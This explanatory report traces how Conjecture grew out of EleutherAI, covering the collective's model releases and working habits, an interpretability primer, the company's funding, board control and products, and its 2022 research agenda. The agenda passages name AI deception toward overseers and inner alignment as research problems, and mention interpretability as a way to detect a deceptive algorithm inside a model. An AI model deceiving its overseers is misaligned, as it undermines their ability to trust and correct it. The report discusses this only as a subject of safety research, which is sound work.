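# Conjecture's founding by EleutherAI members and its first research agenda

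## EleutherAI before 2022 and the interpretability terms needed here

Conjecture is a London company that works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their developers intend. Connor Leahy and Sid Black, two founders of the volunteer research collective EleutherAI, started it with Gabriel Alfour and announced it in April 2022. This report covers which of EleutherAI's working habits the company kept and why it replaced its first research agenda in 2023.

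### From a Discord server to a 20-billion-parameter model

EleutherAI began in July 2020 on somebody else's server on Discord, a chat platform. OpenAI had recently described GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), but offered the model only through its own interface. According to EleutherAI's (2021) retrospective of its first year, Leahy still had access to many of Google's TPU chips from earlier experiments with GPT-2, and a few people wanted to use them to try to build a public copy of GPT-3. They did not expect to get very far. They moved to their own server, called it LibreAI, and soon renamed it EleutherAI after *eleutheria*, the ancient Greek word for liberty.

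Leahy, Black and Leo Gao were among EleutherAI's founders. Leahy and Black were organisers and leaders until they gave up those roles for Conjecture, as EleutherAI later announced. Stella Biderman, a mathematician who joined in the first summer, became lead scientist of the collective's largest model.

| Release | Date | Size |
|---|---|---|
| The Pile (training text) | 1 January 2021 | 825 GiB from 22 sources |
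| GPT-Neo | 21 March 2021 | 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters |
| GPT-J-6B | June 2021 | 6 billion parameters |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 9 February 2022 | 20 billion parameters |

EleutherAI began by assembling training text, because OpenAI had not released GPT-3's training data. *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) describes the resulting dataset, which combined a filtered web crawl with biomedical papers, court opinions, computer code, patents, books and chat logs. It shows that models the size of GPT-2 learned more from this mixture than from web text alone. Black and Leahy are among the paper's twelve authors.

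The day after the Pile went online, EleutherAI announced that the cloud company CoreWeave would supply graphics processors for a model the size of GPT-3. Neither side paid the other. In return for the processors, EleutherAI promised to thank CoreWeave prominently, make a smaller version of the model that would be cheaper to run, and publish the weights. A chip shortage then delayed the project for months, and in the meantime Ben Wang and others used spare TPUs to train GPT-J-6B.

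In *GPT-NeoX-20B*, Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) describe the model that finally came out of the deal. They trained it on 96 processors. Black was the lead developer, and Leahy worked on the part of the paper about alignment. At 20 billion parameters, the model was about a ninth of the size of GPT-3, so EleutherAI never produced the full-size copy it had set out to make. In *EleutherAI*, an account of the collective's methods by five members, Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022) point out that GPT-Neo, GPT-J-6B and GPT-NeoX-20B were each the largest public English model of their type on release. They leave out Megatron, an 11-billion-parameter model, because, they say, it performed worse than much smaller ones.

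### Six working habits

EleutherAI's own documents support a list of six habits, most of them looser in practice than their reputation.

1. The members worked in public channels. Anyone could join the server, and Phang and colleagues report that only a few channels, for administration and moderation, were private. They contrast this with BigScience, a research workshop that used an invitation-only Slack, and with LAION, a maker of open datasets that kept a second, private server. But Leahy has since said that EleutherAI found at least two ways of making models more capable before anyone else and kept them quiet. One was chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers; the collective published on it later. Public did not always mean announced, either. According to EleutherAI's second retrospective, the team left the live training record of GPT-NeoX-20B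 open without telling anyone, and the first outsider known to have noticed was an anonymous user of the message board 4chan.

2. They released code, data and models. Gao and colleagues published the code that builds the Pile; Black and colleagues published their training code, evaluation code and weights. The timing was more casual. GPT-Neo sat on hard drives for months because its makers saw it as a practice run. For GPT-NeoX-20B, EleutherAI (2022) held back the download for seven days as a thank-you to the donors of computing power, and for that week people could try the model only through GooseAI, a service that CoreWeave ran with a partner. Snapshots of the half-trained model went to those who asked for them, and by the second retrospective nobody had seriously asked.

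3. Most of the early members were volunteers without formal credentials in machine learning. Phang and colleagues describe software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields. Academics took part as well: Jason Phang himself was a doctoral student at New York University. Unpaid work had a cost that mattered later, since people lost interest, delivered late or did not deliver.

4. They engineered large models themselves. To train GPT-NeoX-20B, Black and colleagues split the matrices in each layer two ways and the stack of layers four ways, so that one copy of the model filled one eight-processor server and the heaviest traffic stayed inside it. The run crashed more than once because someone had forgotten to move saved checkpoints off a full disk. This was skilled engineering more than new design. The architecture largely followed GPT-3, and the team could not afford to search for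 good training settings, so it interpolated them from OpenAI's published ones.

5. They wrote things up quickly and informally. Phang and colleagues mention blog notes on findings that never became papers, and even citations of the members' own tweets to show who had an idea first. Speed did some damage. The first blog post about GPT-NeoX-20B put it slightly behind a 13-billion-parameter rival, FairSeq, on average across a set of language tasks. A bug in the code that merged the pieces of the model had lowered its scores. In the paper it beat FairSeq on 22 of 32 tasks and lost on four, but people went on asking about its disappointing performance. Nor was everything quick: the paper on VQGAN-CLIP, a popular image generator from the spring of 2021, took about a year.

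6. They justified open models as a help to safety research. EleutherAI's *Why Release a Large Language Model* rests the case mainly on access: interpretability work needs the weights themselves, some abilities appear only in large models, and GPT-3 had already shown that models of its size were not catastrophic. The post also puts more than 99 percent of the damage from GPT-3 at the moment when OpenAI published the paper, because any well-funded group could then copy the recipe. That figure is a judgement, with no calculation behind it.

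Leahy was already making the safety argument around the time the Pile came out, in VentureBeat's *Meet the people trying to replicate and open-source OpenAI's GPT-3*, though members also remember being motivated by boredom, the pandemic and annoyance at having no access to GPT-3. The argument had limits, and EleutherAI wrote that it would not release a quadrillion-parameter model if it had one, since no one could know what such a system might do. Black and colleagues likewise limited their case to "the particular circumstances of this release". So when Leahy adopted secrecy by default at Conjecture, out of concern that alignment work might turn up ideas for more capable AI, he was extending limits on openness that EleutherAI had already accepted.

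### The parts of a network

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain what a trained neural network computes by examining its internal parts. Black and colleagues listed it first among the kinds of alignment research that GPT-NeoX-20B might help with, hoping that researchers could spot a deceptive algorithm inside a model before it caused harm.

The smallest part of a neural network is the neuron. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function. With weights of 2 and −1 and a constant of −1, inputs of 3 and 1 give 6 − 1 − 1 = 4, while inputs of 1 and 3 give 2 − 3 − 1 = −2. The simplest common choice for the fixed function is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. ReLU leaves the 4 unchanged, so the neuron is on, and changes the −2 to 0, so the neuron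 is off. GPT-NeoX-20B uses GELU, a smooth curve of nearly the same shape.

A layer's activations are the outputs of its neurons. This list of numbers defines a point in a space with one axis per neuron. A direction is a vector in that space, which represents a weighted mix of neurons. If two neurons have activations 5 and 0, their value along the direction (0.6, 0.8) is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 0 = 3. The individual neurons correspond to the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1).

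Researchers look at mixtures because single neurons are often hard to interpret. A neuron or direction is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things, like a neuron in an image network that activates for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. It is monosemantic if it responds to only one thing.

Superposition is a proposed explanation for polysemantic neurons, in which a network stores more features than a layer has dimensions by giving them directions that are not at right angles. For example, three features can share two neurons if their directions point 120 degrees apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). When only one feature is present, at strength 1, projecting onto its own direction gives 1 and projecting onto the other two gives −0.5, which a ReLU would turn into zero, so nothing is lost. When two features are present at that strength, they interfere, and the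 projection onto each one's direction is only 0.5. The arrangement works well only if features are rarely active at the same time, and it makes each neuron respond to more than one feature.

GPT-style models are transformers. They cut text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, keep a vector for each token, and revise it layer by layer until it yields a prediction of the next token. This running vector is the residual stream. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write one step as

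$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_\ell(h_\ell),$$

where $h_\ell$ is the stream at layer $\ell$ and $F_\ell$ is whatever the layer adds. Suppose the stream starts at (1, 0), one layer adds (0.5, 1) and the next adds (−0.5, 1). It passes through (1.5, 1) and ends at (1, 2). In GPT-NeoX-20B the vector has 6,144 entries and there are 44 layers.

Some of what a layer adds to the stream comes from its multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. The MLP projects the token's vector onto a larger set of hidden neurons, applies ReLU or GELU, and projects the result back. Each hidden neuron thus has one direction it responds to and another it adds to the stream. For example, a neuron might respond to a mention of France's capital and add a vector that makes the token "Paris" more likely.

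The rest comes from attention heads, which carry information from one token to another. Each head has four matrices. The query and key matrices set how much weight a token gives to each earlier token, and the value and output matrices set what the head copies across. The value and output matrices always act in sequence, so one can multiply them into a single matrix, the OV circuit. If the OV circuit turns an earlier token's vector (2, 3) into (3, 0), and the head gives that token a weight of 0.5, the head adds (1.5, 0) to the later token's stream. Nelson Elhage and colleagues described this decomposition in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), which Black and colleagues cite. GPT-NeoX-20B has 64 heads in each layer. An OV circuit there is a 6,144 by 6,144 matrix, but the value matrix first reduces each token's vector to 6,144 / 64 = 96 numbers, which limits what the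 head can carry.

After the last layer an output matrix, the unembedding $W_U$, converts the stream into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The logit lens performs this conversion early, on a vector from the middle of the network:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \text{LayerNorm}[h_\ell]\,W_U.$$

LayerNorm is a rescaling step that some definitions leave out, including the one in *LLM Microscope* (2025). This example also leaves it out, and uses the stream from before with a vocabulary of three tokens whose columns in $W_U$ are (1, 1) for "Paris", (1, 0) for "London" and (0, −1) for "cheese". At the start, "Paris" and "London" each have a probability of 42 percent. "Paris" rises to 72 percent after one layer and 88 percent at the end, so a researcher can watch the prediction form.

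### Interpretability at EleutherAI by February 2022

EleutherAI's own record in interpretability was thin. In October 2022, Phang and colleagues still called the collective's work in the field "as-of-yet unpublished". EleutherAI had a reading group, which invited researchers to present their new papers, and a code library, *knowledge-neurons*. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, lists the library as first posted in July 2021 and last changed in February 2022. The account that published the package on PyPI, the public index of Python software, is called sdtblck, which looks like a contraction of Sid Black's name, although the page gives no real name.

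The library repeats and extends an experiment by Damai Dai and colleagues (2021), who reported in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* that particular MLP neurons in BERT, a language model from Google, store particular facts. The method starts with several wordings of one fact, for instance seven sentences with a gap where "Paris" belongs. For each sentence, the program raises a neuron's activation in steps from zero to its actual value and adds up the effect on the probability of the right answer. It keeps the highest-scoring neurons, then discards those that do not recur across enough of the sentences, so the remaining neurons should relate to the fact rather than the phrasing. The user can then silence these neurons, amplify them, or overwrite their output weights to make the model name London as the capital of France.

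On BERT, the replication's results were similar to the original's, except that silencing the neurons disturbed unrelated facts somewhat more. Its author suspected that some of the "unrelated" prompts expressed the same fact. The author also added support for GPT-2 and EleutherAI's GPT-Neo models, but had not yet found a good dataset for testing the method on them.

It is doubtful how much such neurons explain. In a forum discussion of *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, one sceptic pointed out that removing them lowered the probability of the correct answer by only 40 percent, so most of the model's knowledge of the fact had to be elsewhere. Researchers at the University of Toronto later used the same method to trace a grammatical feature, whether a determiner is singular or plural, to two neurons. They also found that the patterns the method identifies follow superficial cues,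 such as which words tend to occur together. If the method finds grammar in the same way as it finds facts, "knowledge" is too strong a word for what it finds.

Nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous writer outside the core group, introduced the logit lens in 2020 and showed that GPT-2's intermediate predictions move fairly steadily towards the final one. The lens worked badly on EleutherAI's own models. Nostalgebraist reported in 2021 that it extracted little useful information from the GPT-Neo family, and Belrose and colleagues later found that it gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of the 2.7-billion-parameter version, even in a variant meant to help. This may be partly because the network represents the same feature differently at different depths, while the lens decodes every layer as if it were the last.

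Early in 2022 Igor Ostrovsky, nostalgebraist and Biderman began work on the tuned lens, which was meant to fix problems with the logit lens. It adds a small trained transformation at each layer, $A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell$, fitted to bring the lens's reading as close as possible to the model's final output. Because this training makes some agreement unsurprising, Belrose and colleagues also removed the directions that had the most influence on the lens's reading, and found that this tended to disrupt the model's own output disproportionately. The project stalled when Ostrovsky started a company, and the paper did not appear until March 2023. The logit lens has stayed in use even so, and *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) relies on it, using the tuned lens only as a check, which made no significant difference. In 2022 the logit lens was the version available, and Black, by then at Conjecture, used it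 with Beren Millidge to interpret weight matrices directly.

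## Founding, investors and control of the company

Leahy first thought of starting a company early in EleutherAI's life, but shelved the idea to concentrate on open-source work. He returned to it in the autumn of 2021 because, as he later told an interviewer, his attempts to do research at EleutherAI were not working. He said getting volunteers to finish anything was "like herding cats". Dull jobs suffered most, with bugs left unfixed and data uncollected, because volunteers working in the evening chose the interesting parts. The pandemic hid the problem for a while because they had little else to do.

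At about the same time, Nat Friedman, then chief executive of the code-hosting company GitHub, wrote to EleutherAI to offer help. He gave it money, met Leahy for coffee in Germany, asked whether he had considered founding a company, and suggested he visit the San Francisco Bay Area. The invitation also gave Leahy an excuse to see charitable funders there, chiefly Open Philanthropy and others connected with effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. He was therefore talking to both venture capitalists and philanthropists from the start, and he went back and forth between them for the next year.

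### When it began and who came

Conjecture (2022) publicly announced the company on 8 April 2022, with a list of investors and a first research agenda. Accounts differ on when it started. The founders' retrospective, *Conjecture* (Leahy, Black and colleagues, 2022), dates its formation to March 2022, with three founders and five early employees. Anonymous critics writing in June 2023 dated it to late 2021, with a team of four. An anniversary post on Conjecture's website from February 2024 describes the company two years earlier in a tiny coworking space in central London, which would put its start in February 2022.

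The founders incorporated Conjecture on 9 March 2022, four weeks after EleutherAI released GPT-NeoX-20B, according to Endole's *Conjecture Ltd*, a page of data from the UK company register. The other dates given for the founding probably mark different stages in setting up the company. Leahy said in April 2022 that it had been in the making for close to a year, and a team of four in the winter could easily have grown to eight by March. The project can therefore fairly be dated to late 2021, although the company dates from March 2022.

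Leahy became chief executive, Black chief technology officer and Alfour chief operating officer, according to Plural, an investment firm that backed them. The announcement describes the founders and early staff as mostly EleutherAI alumni and formerly independent researchers. Its only example of an independent researcher is Adam Shimi, who was to run an incubator for new alignment researchers.

Alfour was a member of EleutherAI's online community but not one of its founders or organisers. According to Clearer Thinking's *Is AI going to ruin everything?* (2025), a podcast interview with him, he studied theoretical computer science, developed a programming language straight after university and founded a successful cryptocurrency consultancy in France. He also ran Marigold, a firm with more than 30 staff that did core development work for the Tezos blockchain, so he had experience of running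 a company with a payroll, which Conjecture's other two founders lacked. Using GPT-3 made him worry about catastrophic risks from AI, so he joined the EleutherAI community, where he met Leahy.

The announcement names no EleutherAI members apart from Leahy and Black. Leahy told the interviewer that five core people at EleutherAI had changed jobs as a direct result of it and that four of them had gone into alignment, but he did not say how many of the four had joined Conjecture.

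Leahy and Black had not fully left EleutherAI. In April 2022 Leahy wrote that they still moderated the server, helped with organisation and had a say in which projects to pursue. He had held a day job for most of EleutherAI's existence, so in his view the only change was that the new one was more demanding. But he said that larger open models were no longer a priority for the two of them, and that Black had much less time to work on them. The two later stepped down as organisers, but according to the critics, Leahy sat on the board of the non-profit that EleutherAI set up in 2023.

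The other board member the critics name is Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. In February 2023 Mostaque said that EleutherAI had "basically split into two", with the capabilities people going to Stability and the alignment people to Conjecture, both in London. There is some truth in this. Mostaque had been active on EleutherAI's server and, as the critics understood it, recruited much of his first team there. Stability also supplied much of EleutherAI's computing power and for a time employed some of its key staff.

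But Mostaque's remark goes too far as a description of EleutherAI itself. Leahy had insisted in April 2022 that Conjecture and EleutherAI were separate and that EleutherAI's other projects were not slowing down, and EleutherAI kept publishing, including interpretability work such as the tuned lens. Mostaque was describing where some of its leading members had found paid work. He also credited his own company with the larger share of EleutherAI's well-known name.

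### The case for a for-profit company

The weekend after the announcement, the company took questions on the Alignment Forum, a website where alignment researchers publish and debate research. Most of what Leahy said there about money is in *AMA Conjecture, A New Alignment Startup* (adamShimi, 2022), a thread Shimi opened.

Leahy thought it quite possible that AI as generally capable as people would arrive within five years, and he told the interviewer that even a 30 percent chance of this was enough to act on. He argued that a company that took the possibility seriously had to grow fast. Within five years, he wanted Conjecture to be able to spend a billion dollars on many teams of three to ten people, each working on a different approach to alignment. To start, he wanted an eight-figure sum, at least $10 million.

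He wrote that charitable funders were good at small and medium-sized grants but were generally not interested in giving that much to an unproven team with slightly unusual ideas. He had also found that their money came with more hurdles and conditions than venture capital, though some of his colleagues had expected the opposite. According to the announcement, a company that appeals to more investors can more easily choose those who support its purpose and more safely promise researchers several years of work.

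Leahy argued that products would keep the company funded. He believed that language models had improved so quickly that most of their profitable uses were still untouched, so a company could support itself by selling dull business software without training models more capable than those that already existed. Separate teams would build this software on the company's internal models, and the researchers would hardly notice. He told the interviewer that he also expected a for-profit company to hire more easily and last longer.

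He did not present any of this as a principle, and wrote that the strategy would have changed if Open Philanthropy and FTX had offered $200 million a year for alignment work. FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was then a major donor to EA causes.

Ethan Perez, an AI safety researcher, questioned the plan. He argued that FTX and other EA donors already had plenty of money for safety work and did not ask for a product. Leahy replied that FTX's charitable fund had not existed when he and his colleagues started out. Perez also said that building and maintaining products takes a lot of effort, and Leahy pointed to the separate product teams. Perez's last objection was that profitable products are especially likely to speed up the race between AI companies. Leahy replied that the market was so large that Conjecture would hardly need to compete with anyone.

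Perez's first objection looked weaker seven months later, when the FTX money was gone, but the other two were stronger. In his reply about effort, Leahy assumed that the founders of a new company, who have little attention to spare, could run two businesses without their attention shifting from one to the other.

Perez also asked why the founders had not joined a laboratory that already had large models and the infrastructure to train them. Leahy answered that newcomers cannot walk into someone else's organisation and demand a team for their own ideas about GPT. Training their own models would also let them run controlled experiments, for example on how a model changes during training. He did not expect this to take too many developer hours, because he and Black had already done it at EleutherAI. The volunteers' experience in engineering large models was therefore part of what the company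 offered investors.

### Who invested, and how much

The announcement names seven investors, "among others":

- Nat Friedman
- Daniel Gross, an investor who had co-founded a start-up accelerator
- Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe
- Arthur Breitman, a co-founder of Tezos
- Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI
- Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX

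Friedman came through EleutherAI, and Breitman presumably through Alfour. Ian Hogarth invested through Plural. Plural's page does not give a sum or a date.

The usual figure for Conjecture's funding is the critics' estimate that it raised roughly $10 million in 2022, mostly from commercial investors. The critics knew of no later round. Welcome to the Jungle, a recruitment site, lists two seed rounds of $10 million each, in February and October 2022. The site could easily have entered one round twice, and the February date is before the company legally existed, so at best it refers to an agreement to invest.

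The accounts are better evidence, and they support the higher total. Endole gives the figures for the end of 2024 and the change over the year, which together imply the figures for the end of 2023.

| | End of 2023 | End of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | £7.7 million | £2.9 million |
| Total assets | £8.9 million | £4.3 million |
| Liabilities | £21.1 million | £0.4 million |
| Net assets | −£12.2 million | £4.0 million |
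| Employees | 25 | 21 |

The company had net assets of minus £12.2 million, so it had lost at least that much since its founding, and it still had £7.7 million in the bank. Someone had therefore put in something like £20 million by the end of 2023. Two rounds of $10 million, worth around £16 million at the exchange rates of the time, would account for most of that, whereas $10 million alone is only about £8 million. The remaining few million pounds could be ordinary debts, interest or further investment.

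The liabilities then fell by £20.8 million in 2024, to almost nothing. The company cannot have paid them off, because its cash fell by only £4.8 million. Endole does not explain the change, but most likely investors' money had been counted as debt until it converted into shares, which is a common arrangement. The company filed shareholder resolutions and new articles of association in January 2024, which would be consistent with a conversion. If that is what happened, and no other new money came in, the company lost about £4.6 million in 2024, the difference between the fall in liabilities and the £16.2 million rise in net assets.

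The founders wanted much more money. Leahy told the interviewer that he had people to hire, projects for them and managers to look after them, and lacked only the money. So the company turned to the philanthropists whose conditions he had complained about in April. Its staff spent a month in the Bay Area, where three or four of them worked from an office popular with alignment researchers, joined by others on one day to make about eleven. The company later disclosed that in August 2022 it had discussed its plans on Slack with the team of FTX's charitable Future Fund and about 15 of the fund's regrantors, people authorised to recommend grants on its behalf.

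By the critics' account, Conjecture's attempt to raise money from EA sources largely failed, and the company received far less than it had asked for. Leahy and colleagues say that dealing with alignment funders took much longer than they had expected and used up the time of senior people who could have been doing research. Worse, they say, the company spent a few months over-optimising its research to be legible to funders, which slowed it down. Critics of the for-profit model had worried that investors would distort the research, but in 2022 the distortion the founders reported came from seeking money from charities.

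FTX, whose founder Sam Bankman-Fried was one of the investors Conjecture had named in April, filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. Conjecture also lost the FTX Future Fund as a possible funder. On 23 November, Leahy and colleagues wrote that even before "recent events" the field had too little money to support ambitious plans, and that in hindsight they should have worked on products and venture capital earlier.

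### Votes and board seats

Conjecture promised researchers that outsiders would not be able to redirect their work, and the founders tried to ensure this by keeping control of the company. In April 2022 Leahy told commenters that he held the board's only seat and would have three votes if the board grew. The founders held a supermajority of the voting shares and had told investors that they never wanted to give up control, even if the company went public.

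Leahy's triple vote let him outvote one or two other directors with one vote each, and force a tie against three. It would take at least four other directors to outvote him, and since the founders had most of the voting shares, they could normally decide whether anyone joined the board.

The board did grow at some point, because Endole records that Black resigned as a director on 20 December 2023. With two directors, Leahy could have carried any vote. Since Black's resignation, Endole has listed Leahy as the only director and the only "person with significant control", a legal term that covers, among others, anyone with more than a quarter of the shares or votes. The critics understood in June 2023 that venture investors owned around a third of the company. If Endole and the critics are both right, that third must be split among several investors. If most of the investors' money did not convert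 into shares until 2024, it carried few or no votes throughout the first research agenda.

So there was little risk that investors would vote to end the research. A forum user called Chinese Room raised a different weakness of the arrangement in April 2022, asking what would keep Conjecture on humanity's side if it were the first to build a powerful, aligned AI. Leahy answered that people have no reliable way to guarantee their good intentions to one another and that most attempts to do so are "security theater". He could only point to his record and pledge to remain in control. Another user, Ofer, asked whether Leahy could hand that control to a person of his choice, and Leahy did not reply.

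The critics thought a pledge was not enough. They suggested moving the voting rights to a board of independent advisers once the company passed some threshold, such as a certain valuation or signs that human-level AI was close. The founders and investors would keep their financial stakes. The critics also preferred OpenAI's structure, in which a non-profit controlled the commercial arm. That comparison looked weaker after November 2023, when OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and within days he was reinstated and most of the board had left. Formal control is worth less when staff and funders oppose the people who hold it. This also applies to Conjecture, because a founder with every vote would still need funding.

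The pledge to remain in control lasted about four years. Leahy was the company's chief executive until 2026 and is now US director of ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, according to Wikipedia's *Connor Leahy*. ControlAI's *Gabriel Alfour* says that Alfour helped Andrea Miotti found the non-profit.

### Products, and what investors wanted

Conjecture announced that it would be a company with products, but it had not yet chosen any. Leahy mentioned access to useful models, interpretability tools and ordinary business software as possibilities. The company planned to spend its first few months on infrastructure and models, then build prototypes and develop whichever proved most popular. When asked how long the investors would wait for a profit, Leahy replied that they cared more about progress, and that AI was moving too fast for it to make sense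 to settle on a main product.

By November 2022 Conjecture had a small product team and some early demonstrations. It was moving this work into a separately branded arm, Lemma Labs, which would try out many ideas on outside testers. It also repeated its promise not to build models beyond the state of the art. Early in 2023 it released Verbalize, a speech-to-text program. The critics found Verbalize easy to use but, as far as they could tell, no more powerful than free models such as OpenAI's Whisper. It also had several established competitors. The critics estimated that about a third of the company's staff were then working on products.

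Ben Pace, who had hosted the team in the Bay Area, responded to the retrospective with some alarm. He wrote that products were potentially "the beginning of the end", because nobody worried about AI should be adding to the hype or proving how profitable it can be. He also thought a product business might need three to five years of concentrated effort before it was clearly profitable, which would destroy the company's focus on alignment in the meantime. He could imagine an ethical version, in a small market that Conjecture had to itself and with no mention of machine learning in the branding. But he said the company had turned out more competent and more focused on alignment than he had expected, and he admitted that he did not know what he would do in its place if rich donors would not pay.

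The critics objected that if Conjecture found a product that sold, a rival could copy it and run the copy on a better model. Conjecture would then have to train a better model itself, which would make it part of the race, or rent one from a leading laboratory, which would send that laboratory its customers' money. Leahy had partly anticipated this in April 2022, when he said the company would compete on how quickly it could build and test ideas, not on the power of its models. But speed protects a company only until others catch up, and Verbalize started without a lead.

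It is hard to establish how strongly the investors themselves pushed for profit. Plural gave both safety and commercial reasons for investing. It said that alignment is an unsolved problem that needs major breakthroughs, and that customers will prefer safer models, so alignment will probably become a selling point. The critics regarded Friedman as a sceptic about AI risk and a strong advocate of open source, which would make him an unusual backer for a company that kept its work secret by default. Citing unnamed sources, they also reported that Leahy stressed products to investors and safety to alignment funders. A commenter who had asked current and former employees heard instead that Leahy was very direct with investors about wanting to reduce the risk of catastrophe. Neither side could publish its evidence, and both accounts could be true of different meetings.

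The record up to 2023 suggests that the pressure came more from the need to raise the next round than from any investor's wishes. Leahy and colleagues moved towards products in November 2022 because the philanthropic money had not come. There is no sign that a shareholder forced them to, or that the company broke its promise about the most capable models. The change did take people and attention, as Perez had warned.

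### Paid staff in place of volunteers

Conjecture offered pay competitive with that at Facebook, Amazon, Apple, Netflix and Google (FAANG). In the first announcement, the founders sought staff with skills they had lacked at EleutherAI, especially infrastructure engineers who had worked with supercomputers, as well as one or two web developers.

The founders also wanted staff to work together in person. EleutherAI had operated on a chat server, but Leahy now argued that debating research proposals face to face and writing code in pairs was helpful. He did not insist on it, and some staff spent a few months a year with their families abroad, while others could not move to London. The company began in a temporary office in Southwark and hoped to become a centre for the field in Europe, which would give it access to people who could not move to the United States.

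Conjecture stayed closer to EleutherAI in how it recruited. It invited anyone with experience of large models or interesting theoretical work to apply, and it accepted Alignment Forum posts as applications. This let it judge applicants by their work rather than by where they had studied, in keeping with EleutherAI's indifference to credentials. But while anyone could join EleutherAI, Conjecture's founders chose whom to hire, and the Alignment Forum restricts who may post. The company did almost no advertising for its first hiring round beyond one post on LessWrong, the forum's larger sister site. Leahy was delighted with the results and judged about one in three applicants to be really good.

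Employees also kept some of their old independence. In January 2023 a software engineer wrote on the recruitment site Welcome to the Jungle that everyone at the company "owns their own set of projects". Employees have reason to be positive there, but the description fits a company that hoped to run many small teams at once.

The critics thought Conjecture had too few senior people to teach its junior hires, because its leaders had little research experience and had grown the company quickly. They advised it to stop hiring juniors until it had a research direction worth expanding. The commenter who had spoken to employees disagreed. Several current and former staff had told him that someone who wanted a career in alignment would learn more at Conjecture than on a Google team that did not work on alignment.

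Conjecture soon stopped growing. The critics counted at least 22 people in June 2023 and attributed that year's slowdown to a lack of money. Leahy had hoped to multiply the company's small teams with a billion dollars, but it had enough people for only a handful of them, with 25 employees in 2023 and 21 in 2024.

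## The research agenda of April 2022 and its work outside interpretability

In less than a page of the April 2022 announcement, Conjecture's founders set out what these small teams would study. They committed the company to prosaic alignment, which means aligning AI built with current machine-learning methods, without assuming a new paradigm. Conjecture would train and study large models, using what the founders had learned at EleutherAI. It would also work on conceptual problems, including deception, in which an AI system misleads the people overseeing it, and inner alignment, the question of whether a trained system pursues the objective its developers used to train it.

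The plan rested on three assumptions about AI. The founders expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as generally capable as people, to arrive soon. They mostly accepted the scaling hypothesis, which holds that neural networks keep gaining abilities as developers add parameters, data and computing power, without any fundamentally new idea. They also thought the first AGI would probably use modern architectures and training methods, in which case studying GPT-3 meant studying an early version of the dangerous system. Findings about language models might not carry over if AGI needed a different kind of machine. Leahy did not expect that, but in adamShimi's question thread he agreed that practice at building alignment methods could have a high impact even then.

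Charlie Steiner, a regular on the forum, asked in the same thread whether interpretability tools developed at the time would still work on more general systems that act in the real world. Much of the agenda depended on whether they would. Leahy replied that he expected them to, but that explaining why might spread harmful information, so he wanted to have the explanation reviewed internally first. Another user later asked what the review had decided but got no answer, and the company never gave its reasons in that thread.

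In its announcement, Conjecture listed three initial directions: new ways of thinking about language models, mechanistic interpretability for very large networks, and the history and philosophy of alignment research. It also promised an incubator for independent researchers.

### Interpretability for models with billions of parameters

Conjecture said its interpretability work would resemble that of Chris Olah and David Bau. Olah is known for studying circuits, small groups of neurons whose weights researchers trace to explain one computation, such as how an image network recognises a curve. Bau's group had recently published a method for locating and editing facts stored in a GPT model. Conjecture wanted to do less circuits-style work and more research whose findings would apply to models with many billions of parameters.

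GPT-NeoX-20B, for example, has 44 layers. If each layer has the usual four hidden neurons for each of the 6,144 entries in the residual stream, the model has about 1.1 million hidden neurons. A researcher who spent only ten minutes on each one would need about 90 years of full-time work to study them all, and would still not know how they work together.

The announcement gave three examples of what the company might do instead. One was locating and editing factual knowledge in a language model, which was also the purpose of EleutherAI's *knowledge-neurons* library.

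Another approach was to use deep learning to do the interpreting, for instance by training a language model to label each neuron or circuit with a meaning. This would address the 90 years directly if someone could check the labels. Black and Beren Millidge tried a simple version with GPT-3 in November 2022.

The last example was to study the general procedures behind in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from its prompt without any change to its weights. If a prompt pairs "cat" with "chat" and "dog" with "chien", and then gives "bread", a good model continues with "pain". The project would have tried to find out what inside the network turns the two examples into a rule for translating into French.

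Conjecture hoped all this work would produce tools for applying alignment proposals to real networks, and findings that would put conceptual problems in concrete terms. The examples did not include the interpretability team's main project of 2022, which was on regions of activation space called polytopes.

### Beside Redwood Research and Anthropic

Conjecture considered itself closest in spirit to Redwood Research, a non-profit in the San Francisco Bay Area that also worked on aligning present-day models. When Ethan Perez asked how the two differed, Leahy said that Conjecture's agenda had "higher variance" because it added conceptual research and research about research. Conjecture would also train its own large models, whereas he believed Redwood used public ones. He thought some properties he wanted to study might appear only in models close to the state of the art, most of which were private.

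In November 2022, Leahy and colleagues reported that they had an in-house system for running large models and doing interpretability research on them, which they considered comparable to those of many large industrial laboratories. They did not mention any newly trained model.

Conjecture shared the scaling hypothesis and an interest in mechanistic interpretability with Anthropic, an AI company founded by former OpenAI staff, but promised more emphasis on conceptual work. It did not want people to think of it as a rival in building AGI. Its website at first called it "an artificial general intelligence company". When the forum user Ofer asked how this fitted with avoiding a race, Leahy called the wording overzealous and said the company would change it.

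Conjecture therefore differed from both laboratories in its conceptual work. Its most visible authors in this area were Adam Shimi and a pseudonymous researcher called janus.

### Language models as simulators

On 2 September 2022 janus published *Simulators* on the Alignment Forum. The essay starts from the observation that most alignment theory had been developed for agents, systems that choose actions to reach a goal. GPT-3 did not seem to have such a goal, but it could write convincingly as a character who did.

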